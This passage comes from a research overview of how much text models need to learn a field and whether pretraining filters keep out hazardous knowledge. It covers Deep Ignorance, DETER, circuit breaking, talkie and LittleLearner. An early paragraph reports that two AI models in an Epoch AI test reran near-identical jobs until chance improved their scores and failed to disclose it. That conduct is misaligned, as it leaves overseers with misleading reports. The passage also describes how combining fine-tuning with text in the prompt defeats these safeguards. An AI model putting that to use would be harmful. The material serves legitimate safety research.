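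The weakest part of the argument is the trend behind it. Forethought defines software progress as "getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data" and extrapolates it. But the published rates measure only the reduction in compute. Forethought accepts that much of this reduction may come from better data, and that progress could stall if new algorithms help only in ever larger training runs. The human brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but it isn't evidence that researchers are close to discovering how to do it.

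Epoch AI has tested something close to step 1. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on AI chips and asked them to invent a better way of fine-tuning a model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The target was a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and neither properly disclosed doing so.

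Newer models still couldn't fully match the human paper, even though they had probably trained on it. This is evidence that AI can't yet carry out such a project unaided, although Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier would have. The test provides little evidence about step 3, because it involved fine-tuning and didn't measure how much text a model needs in pretraining.

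An experiment by the AI company Prime Intellect addresses that question more directly. It had AI agents reduce the number of training steps that a small GPT model needs to reach a fixed loss. They cut it from 3,290 to 2,726, while the best human entry was 2,600. If every step processes the same amount of text, the agents' version needed about 17% less text. The agents refined the optimiser but found no fundamentally new method. So AI can already make small improvements in data efficiency, but a learner like the one in step 3 would require a many-thousandfold improvement.

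### Gwern's proposal

The writer Gwern thinks a different way of training ordinary neural networks may close the gap. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern labels speculative, he suggests that current models learn too greedily, with training quickly settling on a nearby solution that combines memorised text with statistical shortcuts. This works well on familiar material but fails in odd ways elsewhere. A solution based on the underlying rules may exist, but the parameters would have to change much more to reach it.

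The inspiration is an effect called grokking. In the original experiment, a small network memorised the answers to all its arithmetic practice problems but failed on new ones. After much longer training, it began to solve the new ones too, because it had replaced memorisation with a general method. Strong weight decay makes this more likely.

To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern proposes a combination that developers normally avoid:

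- An enormous model, with more than 10 trillion and perhaps 100 trillion parameters, so that training has many possible routes to a better solution.
- A small corpus of about 100 million words, heavily filtered and as varied as possible, so that the model has little to gain from memorising.
- A learning rate that repeatedly rises very high and falls again. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. High values push the model out of its current solution, and low values let it refine the next one.

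Gwern expects such a model to look like a failure for most of its training. Its loss would jump every time the learning rate rose, and it would know few facts. Later, many abilities would appear at about the same time. It would then handle unusual problems and inputs altered slightly to fool it much better.

Training a model with 100 trillion parameters on one pass through 133 million tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, roughly a seventh of what Chinchilla's training took. A hundred passes would take about 14 times as much as Chinchilla. Handling a model of that size would be harder than supplying the computation, because its parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each.

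Existing experiments support parts of the idea. Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun entrants got their best results from models that were very large for their training text, using strong weight decay and many passes. q0 repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate. But none of them found anything like a sudden change to human-like learning. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single 1.4-billion-parameter model already came close to the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Gwern could reply that weight decay alone is probably not enough, that the models were thousands of times too small, and that average loss is the wrong measure.

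Those replies make the proposal hard to disprove, because anyone whose experiment fails may have stopped too soon. Gwern does suggest a smaller test, in which researchers would select the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and compare training methods on those alone. If the proposal is right, the new method would start out worse but improve faster with more training, and eventually overtake the standard one.

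### Whether developers need to close the gap

Developers may have little commercial reason to close the gap. Patel thinks it is enormous, but he also explains why companies can tolerate it. If a person had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer, nobody would pay for the training. But a company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of conversations, so even very inefficient training can pay for itself. Much office work also consists of common tasks, and developers can collect examples of those.

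This reasoning is weaker for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems. It also depends on a supply of new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* notes that most of the text collections it compared were selected from the same archive of web pages, and that there is a limit to how much selection can help. If model-generated text turns out to be a poor substitute for new data, developers will have a stronger reason to make models learn more from the data they have. Some young companies are already working on this problem, including Q Labs and Flapping Airplanes, which launched in 2026 to train models on far less data.

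Patel doesn't conclude that the gap will last. He says the leading companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers improve sample efficiency, much as Forethought expects. Byrnes expects language models to be replaced by a new kind of AI that would not get its abilities from a large body of training data. If he is right, the gap could stay wide for years and then close suddenly.

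### How long different rates would take

The table shows how long it would take to close a 100,000-fold gap if data efficiency improved by the same factor every year. It is not a forecast, because these rates may not continue.

| Improvement each year | Years to close the gap | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.11 times | about 110 | rough estimate from the 2019–2025 recipes |
| 2 times | 17 | none |
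| 3 times | 10 | the rate for computation, if all of it had saved text |
| 10 times | 5 | Anson Ho's best guess for computation, on the same assumption |

How long the gap takes to close depends much more on the rate of progress than on the gap's size. If the gap halved every year, a 50,000-fold gap would take 16 years to close and a 500,000-fold gap would take 19.

A filter could lose much of its value long before then. If it removes 98% of the unwanted text, a fiftieth of that text stays in the corpus. If data efficiency for that subject improved fiftyfold, a model could learn as much from the remaining text as today's models learn from all of it. That would take less than six years if efficiency doubled every year.

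## How a trained model learns a new field from one book

A trained model can learn many of the facts in a short collection of texts, but training it directly on those texts usually works badly. Researchers get much better results when a language model first rewrites the material in many ways, producing hundreds of times as many tokens as the original. Training on these rewrites greatly improves recall, but it has improved the ability to solve hard problems much less. A model with the original text in its prompt usually still does at least as well as one trained on the rewrites.

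These experiments concern marginal efficiency, because they start from models already trained on trillions of tokens. They cover harmless subjects, such as short stories, Wikipedia articles, company reports and physics.

### Why training on the book itself teaches little

In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) contrast a hypothetical new branch of mathematics, covered only in a few textbooks, with linear algebra, which also appears in lecture notes, forum answers and computer programs. Citing earlier research, they say that a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. A textbook may state the fact only once. Developers who adapt a model to medicine, law or programming therefore usually train it on billions of tokens.

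One symptom is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. If its training text says that the author of a certain novel is Ada Brill, it may fail when asked what Ada Brill wrote.

Models can also recite a fact without being able to use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught small Qwen 3 models invented facts, for example that the metal Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the right conclusion, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. When training repeated the same sentence in two formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. With 24 varied examples per fact, the difference was only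 3 to 4 points.

More varied examples helped the models use the facts, even when the examples only asked the model to recall or rephrase a fact and never showed how to apply it. More repetition did not help the models do this.

Learning new facts can also make a model forget earlier ones. After O'Neill and colleagues taught a model 20 facts one at a time, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 if they had trained it on repeated sentences, and 46% if they had used varied examples. The way they taught the *later* facts mattered most. The model often still gave a forgotten fact's original sentence a higher probability than it had before training. But even with varied examples it got more than half of the questions wrong, and a textbook contains far more than 20 facts.

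### Writing new text about a small corpus

Yang and colleagues call their remedy synthetic continued pretraining. It turns a small corpus into a large one and then resumes pretraining on the result. Their version, EntiGraph, has three steps:

1. A language model reads a document and lists its entities, which include people, places and concepts.
2. For many pairs and triples of entities, it writes a passage about how they are related in the document.
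3. The student model trains on all of these passages.

A linear algebra textbook might yield the entities "vector" and "linear space", and a passage explaining that a vector is an element of a linear space. Combining entities easily provides variety, since a list of 50 contains 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens about them, 350 times the original length, and Llama 3 8B made two training passes through this synthetic text. The model's accuracy on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions, answered without the articles, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles made the model worse. Training on paraphrases worked better than training on the originals, but accuracy rose more slowly as the amount of paraphrased text grew.

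Accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of synthetic text, up to the full 455 million tokens. Each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, so each extra point required more text than the last.

A simple mathematical model helps explain the trend. Suppose a document directly states the relation between any two entities with a small probability *p*, and a model that trains on the document memorises only those relations. Each piece of synthetic text takes two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations connects them, such as A to B and B to C, the text spells out how the first entity relates to each of the others in the chain. After *t* pieces of text, the share of all possible relations that the model knows is approximately

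*p* + *C* × (1 − Σ *μ*(*k*) × (1 − *a*ₖ)^*t*)

Here *C* is the share of pairs that some chain connects. The sum sorts these pairs into groups, where *μ*(*k*) is the proportion in group *k* and *a*ₖ is the chance that the model learns a particular relation in that group from one piece of text. The model learns relations that lie on many chains quickly and the rest much more slowly. Accuracy therefore rises fast at first, then roughly log-linearly, and finally levels off. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely. It also implies a ceiling, because the model can learn from this kind of synthetic text only what follows from the source.

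GPT-4 might have added its own knowledge, an objection that also applies to Kim and colleagues' megadocs. Yang describes testing this by repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the student, as the writer. Accuracy was lower for any given amount of text but rose at the same rate. With 334 million tokens, the student still beat the 51.3% that GPT-4 scored without the articles. This is good evidence that most of the gain came from the articles.

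Synthetic text can also contain errors. The researchers checked 150 sentences written by GPT-4 and judged about half to be subjective. The source articles supported 94% of the rest, but those articles were fairly simple, and Yang expects more invented claims when the source is, for example, a complex research paper.

A second experiment used a source closer to a textbook, 15 lecture transcripts from technical courses such as machine learning, totaling 124,000 tokens. After the model trained on 32 million tokens of synthetic text, about 260 times the length of the transcripts, its score on exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9%. That is a third of the gain on the articles.

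### Letting the model choose how to study

With EntiGraph, the model studies every document the same way. With *Active Reading*, a method from researchers at Meta and Berkeley, the model first suggests ways to study a particular document, such as putting historical events on a timeline, making up quiz questions or looking for analogies. It then follows each suggestion and trains on what it has written. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared this with simpler methods, using Llama 3.1 8B. One test consisted of obscure questions about Wikipedia articles, and the other of questions about companies' financial reports.

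| What the model trained on | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| The original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, better of two versions | 66.3% | 26.8% |
| Nothing new, but with the documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

The model answered about four times as many Wikipedia questions correctly as one trained on the original documents, and about two and a half times as many financial questions. Lin and colleagues report these improvements as 312% and 160%.

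Each test used about 4 billion words of generated text. The Wikipedia questions drew on about 0.1% of the encyclopedia's 6 million articles, so the model wrote very roughly 670,000 words about each article. Judging by the training settings, it then processed about 10 billion tokens, a tenth of them ordinary pretraining text.

Variety again seems to explain Active Reading's advantage. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, but they were much more repetitive. Using a stronger model to generate the text was unnecessary, and may even have been a disadvantage. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% after training on its own text and 62.3% after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model.

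The Wikipedia result overstates what the method could do with a completely new book. Llama's pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so some of the training may have strengthened facts it had partly learned. The prompt for the best version also included the hint that the model was preparing for a trivia competition, although the version without this hint still reached 63.3%.

Accuracy on the original questions also fell substantially when the researchers added up to 16 times as many articles. They fixed this by letting each training step change the parameters more and by mixing in much more ordinary text. They then generated a trillion tokens about all of Wikipedia and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens, half of them ordinary text. Its score on a set of obscure factual questions rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, ahead of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. But its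 score on school mathematics problems fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and on short programming tasks from 48.0% to 39.4%.

### Rewarding useful notes

A model can also learn to write better study material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, use reinforcement learning to do this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several lists of its implications.
2. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each list.
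3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the list whose copy scored best, so that it writes more lists like it.

After this training, fine-tuning on the model's own notes produced a score of 47.0%, compared with 33.5% for fine-tuning on the passages alone. The model's notes also worked better than notes written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A model that has learned to take useful notes could apply the same skill to a new book on an unfamiliar subject. But the method takes a lot of computation to develop, because the developer must train and test a copy of the model to evaluate each set of notes. The developer also needs questions with known answers to calculate the rewards.

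Zweiger and colleagues tried the same idea on visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a rule and then has to apply it. The model chose how to create extra practice examples, for instance by rotating or reflecting the originals, and how fast to learn from them. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the reward training. The test was small, with five attempts at each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right training.

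### In the prompt or in the parameters

The simplest alternative is to leave the model unchanged and put the text in its prompt when needed. If the text is too long, a search program can find the most relevant passages and insert only those. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short.

Retrieval did slightly better than EntiGraph in Yang's comparison. With retrieved passages, the original Llama 3 8B correctly answered 60.4% of the questions about the articles, compared with 56.2% for the model that had trained on synthetic text and answered from memory. Training provided about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Using both raised the score to 62.6%, so training added something that the passages alone did not.

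The search program found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, so most of the remaining errors came from how the model used the article. GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the right article in its prompt. How much a model can learn from a page in its prompt depends heavily on how capable it already is.

Having the documents in the prompt gave a larger advantage on the financial questions that Lin and colleagues used, many of which require calculation or reasoning. Llama scored 44.4% with the documents in its prompt and 26.8% after Active Reading. The two methods produced almost equal scores on the Wikipedia questions, but a larger model with the documents in its prompt reached 90.6%.

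Prompts can also hold notes that a model has written for itself. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, including some that revise such notes and others that change its parameters. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. A method called GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. It greatly improved the model's finance score, but almost all of that gain disappeared once GEPA rewrote the instructions for biology. Self-distillation changes the parameters while keeping the model's predictions close to its earlier ones. With this method, the model finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

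The result was different when the model had to replace outdated facts with new ones from later versions of Wikipedia. With GEPA, the model learned the most new facts but did somewhat worse on facts that hadn't changed. Its score on those unchanged facts fell further with self-distillation, from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1. Neither approach was better for every kind of learning, and larger models or models that reason before answering might behave differently.

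Unlike rewritten notes, a textbook stays the same, so someone who has it can put the same pages back in the prompt later, whatever the model has learned since.

### One book, counted both ways

Suppose someone wants a model to learn a book of 250,000 tokens, or about 190,000 words. If the amount of synthetic text grew in proportion to the source, the totals would be:

| What is counted | Tokens |
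|---|---|
| The book | 250,000 |
| Synthetic text, in the same proportion as for the lectures | 65 million |
| Synthetic text, in the same proportion as for the articles | 88 million |
| Two training passes through the larger amount | 175 million |

The model learns from the same amount of source text as a person who reads the book once, but it trains on 700 times as much text. That is 175 million tokens, almost as many as Dwarkesh Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood. Even after this training, the model would still get many questions about the book wrong.

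A developer could train on less text than these amounts and accept a smaller gain. The amounts are also small compared with those used in pretraining. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 175 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^18 operations, roughly 0.001% of what pretraining it on 15 trillion tokens takes. Writing the synthetic text and mixing in ordinary text to limit forgetting would take more computation.

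Putting the whole book in the prompt uses 250,000 tokens for each separate question, so the model would process 175 million tokens over 700 questions. Retrieval greatly reduces this total by supplying only a few passages at a time.

For data filtering, the smaller number matters more, because a user who has the book and a capable writing model can generate the rest.

### From recall to skill

Students read a textbook partly to remember it and partly to learn to do new things. *Machine Studying*, by Li, Battle and Khattab, treats turning this kind of preparation into expertise as the central problem. The paper defines machine studying as an AI system using a corpus to improve itself for later tasks that it hasn't seen in advance. The system may change its parameters, its prompt or the software around the model.

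The ban on previews is a useful standard for judging the methods above. EntiGraph meets it because its prompts contain nothing about the test questions, but the trivia-competition version of Active Reading was designed for a known type of test.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, measured how much skill a model gains from studying. They gave several methods 11 physics textbooks, about 6 million tokens in total, and tested the results on two sets of problems:

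- 88 difficult exercises from the textbooks, which the researchers had removed from the study material.
- 90 problems from physics and astronomy olympiads. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model had failed each of them eight times, but could solve them with hints based on the textbooks.

A problem counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts got every part right. The best method, GEPA, used the exercises to improve the model's instructions. It raised the score on the textbook exercises from 17% to 35%, but the model solved only 7% of the olympiad problems, about six of the 90. Some of those six may have been luck, since the unchanged model would probably have solved a few with another eight attempts.

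Even the gain on the exercises owed less to the textbooks than it seems. Another method, R-Zero, trains a model on problems that the model makes up itself. It used no textbook material, yet it reached nearly 30% on the exercises and 4% on the olympiad problems. The one method that trained the model on questions and answers generated from the textbooks' prose damaged the model's ability to reason at length, so the share of individual olympiad questions it could answer fell from 56% to 35%.

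Running the methods for longer didn't help. One made nearly all its progress in the first 8.5 hours of computation on a single chip and almost none in the next 54. Chen and colleagues conclude that better methods are needed, rather than more data or computation, since the model solved all 90 olympiad problems when it had the hints.

That conclusion is plausible, but the hints gave the model more than the textbooks did. A stronger model wrote the hints after reading the official solutions, and listed which concepts and formulas to use and in what order. Working that out is a large part of solving an olympiad problem. The perfect score is also a result of how the researchers chose the problems. With hints from a different model, the score was 62%.

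Stronger models also gained little from studying. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 40% of the olympiad problems on its first attempt without studying, and 43% with the best study method. It may have had little left to learn from the books, since undergraduate physics is common in pretraining data.

A model can learn a skill from a small amount of text if pretraining has already given it the basis for that skill. Yang describes a 32-billion-parameter model that became good at mathematical reasoning after fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions. Using the full collection of 59,000 was not clearly better. Yang attributes this to an ability already latent in the model, which the examples only brought out.

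Learning from one textbook is therefore partly possible already. A model trained on enough synthetic text can answer many factual questions about a small corpus from memory, and it can usually answer more with the pages in its prompt. None of these experiments shows a model becoming skilled in an unfamiliar field by studying a single book. Physics and mathematics were already familiar to the models, so a cleaner test would use a model whose developers had kept a field out of its training.

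## Teaching a model the field it was trained without

Several groups have trained models on text that leaves out a subject and then tried to teach them that subject. These experiments are the closest tests of the textbook argument so far, because a model pretrained on almost no text about a subject can't just recall it. The models learned a little from examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning taught them more, but after training on the equivalent of 1,200 books, one filtered model still had less knowledge of hazardous biology than an unfiltered model. It could answer questions on the subject, though, when its prompt contained the relevant text. All of these models were much smaller than today's best models.

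### A model from 1930 writes Python

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. Digital computers did not exist then, so the text could not include instructions for programming one.

The researchers tested Talkie on HumanEval, a set of problems that each require writing a short function in the programming language Python. Each answer is checked by running it. The prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. The model had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one correct answer.

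Talkie solved some of the problems. Every correct answer was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to a program in the prompt. In the most impressive case, the prompt showed a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus sign.

Levine and colleagues also trained pairs of models with the same design, one on pre-1931 text and the other on web text, which includes computer code. The web-trained models did far better. The chart of scores gives no exact figures, but its scale runs from 0 to 25%, so even the web-trained models seem to have solved at most about a quarter of the problems. The pre-1931 models improved slowly but steadily as the computation used to train them rose from about 10^19 to 10^22 operations.

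Part of the difference between the pairs may come from the quality of the text. Scanning software misreads many old pages, and in a separate experiment, models trained on uncorrected scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. But some newer text also got into Talkie's corpus, such as modern introductions to old books. Talkie can produce a few details about the Second World War and the United Nations, so its corpus may have included a little about computers too.

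Talkie has also had much more training in programming. To make *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm fine-tuned it on 100,000 step-by-step records of an AI agent fixing software. A similar project, *mini-coder*, used 400,000 such records, totaling about 5.5 billion tokens. If Talkie's records were similar in length, they came to about 1.4 billion tokens, or 5,500 books of 250,000 tokens each.

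The test was SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real problems in existing software. Talkie solved an average of 20 problems out of 446, or 4.5%. A web-trained model with the same fine-tuning solved about 26, or 5.75%. The difference is small enough to be partly chance, so this much fine-tuning may have made up for most of what Talkie had missed. But both models failed on more than 94% of the problems, so the test is a poor measure of which one understood software better.

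### A model that stopped at primary school

A similar experiment, *LittleLearner*, had a more discouraging result for anyone hoping to teach a model something new. Researchers filtered educational web pages to remove what American schools teach after Grade 5, when pupils are about 11. They trained a model with 5 billion parameters on the remaining 88 billion tokens, and an identical model on unfiltered pages. When asked what Schrödinger's cat is, LittleLearner answers that it is a cat with two faces.

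The researchers tested the models on mathematics problems sorted by school grade, and tried three ways of getting LittleLearner past Grade 5.

They first tried making the model larger, training versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The larger versions were much better at primary-school problems and somewhat better at problems from Grades 6 and 7, which still rely on familiar arithmetic. All three scored close to zero on Grade 8 problems.

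Supervised fine-tuning on primary-school material, followed by reinforcement learning, improved LittleLearner's performance on primary-school problems but only slightly on harder ones. Including material from later grades in the practice problems made no difference. This would make sense if the model almost never solved the harder problems, because it would then have had few successes to learn from. The unfiltered model gained considerably more from the same training.

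Finally, the researchers put worked examples in the prompt. For each type of problem, they wrote three new questions with full solutions. These helped a little with primary-school problems and not at all with later ones. Replacing the examples with explanations did not change any of the scores.

None of these experiments is quite the textbook test. The supervised fine-tuning used only primary-school text, and the reinforcement learning supplied harder problems but no book explaining them. The researchers suggest running such a test in future work by introducing negative numbers or algebraic notation after the primary-school phase and measuring how much text the model needs to learn them.

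### Why Talkie did better

Talkie learned something from examples in the prompt and LittleLearner did not, although LittleLearner's examples were more relevant. They showed how to solve the same type of problem, while Talkie's were random functions.

LittleLearner may have failed mainly because its training was narrower than Talkie's. Talkie's training data contained no Python, but it included scientific journals, patents and other writing for adults, which probably covered logic, algebra and secret codes. LittleLearner's corpus left out advanced vocabulary as well as advanced ideas. A developer who filters out hazardous biology but keeps the rest of science produces a model more like Talkie in this respect, so LittleLearner's failure is weak evidence that such a model couldn't learn the missing field.

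Talkie also has 2.6 times as many parameters and trained on three times as much text, so its training took about eight times as much computation. Learning from examples in the prompt tends to improve with scale, and *LittleLearner* acknowledges that its model may be too small to do it well. Neither experiment separated the effect of size from that of breadth.

Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. Talkie needed one correct answer in 100 attempts, whereas LittleLearner's main scores give the share of single attempts that succeed. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

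1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, so the same ability can look like failure with one attempt and success with 100. When the researchers gave LittleLearner 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, it still solved fewer than half as many as the unfiltered model.

How easily a user can check the answers determines which rule matters for filtering. A programmer can run 100 candidate programs in seconds, but someone following laboratory instructions can't easily try 100 versions. For biology, the success rate of a single attempt is therefore usually the better guide.

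### Filtered biology and 1,200 books

Developers have no safety reason to filter out Python or Grade 8 mathematics. *Deep Ignorance* tested something closer to what concerns them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach 6.9-billion-parameter models the biology that had been filtered out of their training data.

The researchers measured knowledge with public multiple-choice questions about a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. A program that always picks the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. On the harder version of the test, where a model rates each answer separately, the filtered models started at chance.

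The teaching material was the scientific papers that had supplied the key terms for the blocklist. The filtered models were trained on these papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. Their scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's, which had no extra training.

At 250,000 tokens per book, 300 million tokens equals 1,200 books. The models were trained on each paper twice, so the distinct text was about 600 books long. That text was also unusually well suited to the test, because the questions drew on the same body of papers. For these models and this training method, a single book would not have come close to replacing what the filter removed.

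A different model or method might need less text. The researchers trained on the papers as written, and models usually learn more from a text after another model has rewritten it in many ways. Their models were also weak, because they stopped pretraining once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original questions. A more capable model might learn faster from the same papers. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their tests show only what their own methods failed to achieve, and that other methods would probably recover more.

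The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many people could afford. The researchers expect obtaining the text to be the greater obstacle. They say creating the collection of papers and the related tests cost over $200,000, and think a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to put together. In a summary of their work, O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". They don't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hope filtering is enough to stop people who have little data. More data-efficient training would weaken that protection.

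### Text in the prompt

The filtered models needed no fine-tuning to answer questions about a biology abstract in the prompt. The unfiltered model did only slightly better, possibly because it could combine the abstract with its own knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues could prevent this with circuit breaking, a method that trains a model's internal processing to fail whenever it deals with a chosen subject. Models with circuit breaking did badly on the questions even when they were given the answer. However, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon restored the knowledge of a model that had circuit breaking but no filtering, while it did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the subject.

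Filtering and circuit breaking therefore protect against different attacks, and models with both defenses resisted most tests better than models with only one. None of them resisted attacks that combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers to include errors, and mixed these versions into the last phase of pretraining. This slowed later learning only slightly, and often raised scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

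### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi found a better use for the removed documents. Their method, DETER, trains a model on filtered text and regularly pushes it away from the text that the filter took out. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field:

1. A classifier ranks the documents in a web corpus by how medical they are. The researchers remove the highest-ranked documents, up to 20% of the corpus.
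2. The model trains on the rest in the usual way.
3. After every 50 steps, the model takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, those that make up the top 5% of the corpus. This makes their actual next tokens *less* probable.

The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles from PubMed each finished model needed to match the loss of an unfiltered model of the same size.

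| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering, then unlearning | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, a model with DETER needed 20 times as much medical text as one with document filtering alone. The side effects were modest. The DETER model's loss on general web text was 0.01 higher than the unfiltered model's. It did slightly worse than the model with filtering alone on questions about biology, the permitted subject closest to medicine.

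The second column partly supports the textbook argument. As the models grew ninefold, the text needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, even though a larger unfiltered model is harder to match. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less fine-tuning, as a share of pretraining, to regain medical knowledge. With DETER, however, larger models were harder to teach.

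How ignorant a model appeared was a poor guide to how hard the model was to teach. The algorithm that adjusts the parameters keeps running averages of its recent adjustments. In a test with the smallest model, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and the backward steps share these averages. The model's loss on medical articles rose by 11, compared with 0.5 when the averages were separate. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the two versions needed almost the same amount of text to catch up. Sharing the averages also badly damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

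All the models eventually caught up, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest one had trained on. The researchers pretrained each model only once, on a harmless subject and at a small scale. They tested fine-tuning but not putting text in the prompt, which a user could still do with a DETER model that can understand the text.

### Half a book or more than a thousand

Glarou and Jaggi's result for filtering alone seems to contradict *Deep Ignorance*. Training on 100,000 tokens, less than half a book, undid the filtering in their experiment, but 305 million tokens were not enough in *Deep Ignorance*.

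| Model | Material supplied | Length in books | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, with examples in the prompt | a few Python functions | far less than one | one-line programs and small edits |
| Talkie, fine-tuned on software records | about 1.4 billion tokens | about 5,500 | 4.5% of problems, against 5.75% for a web-trained model |
| LittleLearner, with examples in the prompt | three worked solutions for each type of problem | far less than one | no gain beyond Grade 5 |
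| *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuned on biology papers | 305 million tokens | about 1,200 | still below the unfiltered model |
| 1.03-billion-parameter model with filtered documents | 0.10 million tokens | 0.4 | matches the unfiltered model's loss |
| 1.03-billion-parameter model with DETER | 2.09 million tokens | 8 | matches the unfiltered model's loss |

Most of the difference probably comes from what the two teams measured. Medical articles have a standard layout and many stock phrases, so a model that has mostly read web pages can quickly lower its loss on them by learning how they are written, before it has learned much medicine. The questions in *Deep Ignorance* test knowledge of particular facts, which a model learns much more slowly.

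The unfiltered models also trained on very different amounts of text. Glarou and Jaggi's largest one trained on about 20 billion tokens of web text, while the one in *Deep Ignorance* trained on 550 billion. Glarou and Jaggi's model had therefore learned little medicine, so a filtered model did not need to learn much to match it.

The smaller number is therefore not evidence that half a book can teach a model medicine. It does mean that a single amount of text can't describe a filter's strength, because the amount needed depends on what the model must be able to do. For dangerous fields, that is practical competence, which neither loss nor multiple-choice questions measure well.

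### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, first author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that the paper may have been too optimistic. He still thinks filtering prevents learning, but he considers it insufficient for open-weight models because users can fine-tune them or put the missing material in the prompt. He argued that aggressive filtering may work for a while but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

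O'Brien also withdrew an argument that he and his colleagues had made in their 2025 paper. They had played down the danger of models that look up hazardous text, because a person with a search engine could find the same text without help. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on the chatbots of the time, which mainly answered questions. He already knows how to program, yet he gets a lot of help from AI agents that run his experiments day and night. Similarly, a model could help someone who already has the hazardous text, by doing the work it describes.

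As a remedy, he proposes research on open-weight models that can neither learn a dangerous subject nor reason about it from the prompt. DETER is a step towards preventing the learning. Circuit breaking prevents the reasoning, but only until someone fine-tunes the model.

O'Brien worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution. One reader, who had seen little about filtering from developers of open-weight models, asked which companies he meant. O'Brien gave the Chinese company Moonshot as an example. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, and Moonshot planned to publish its parameters by 4 November.

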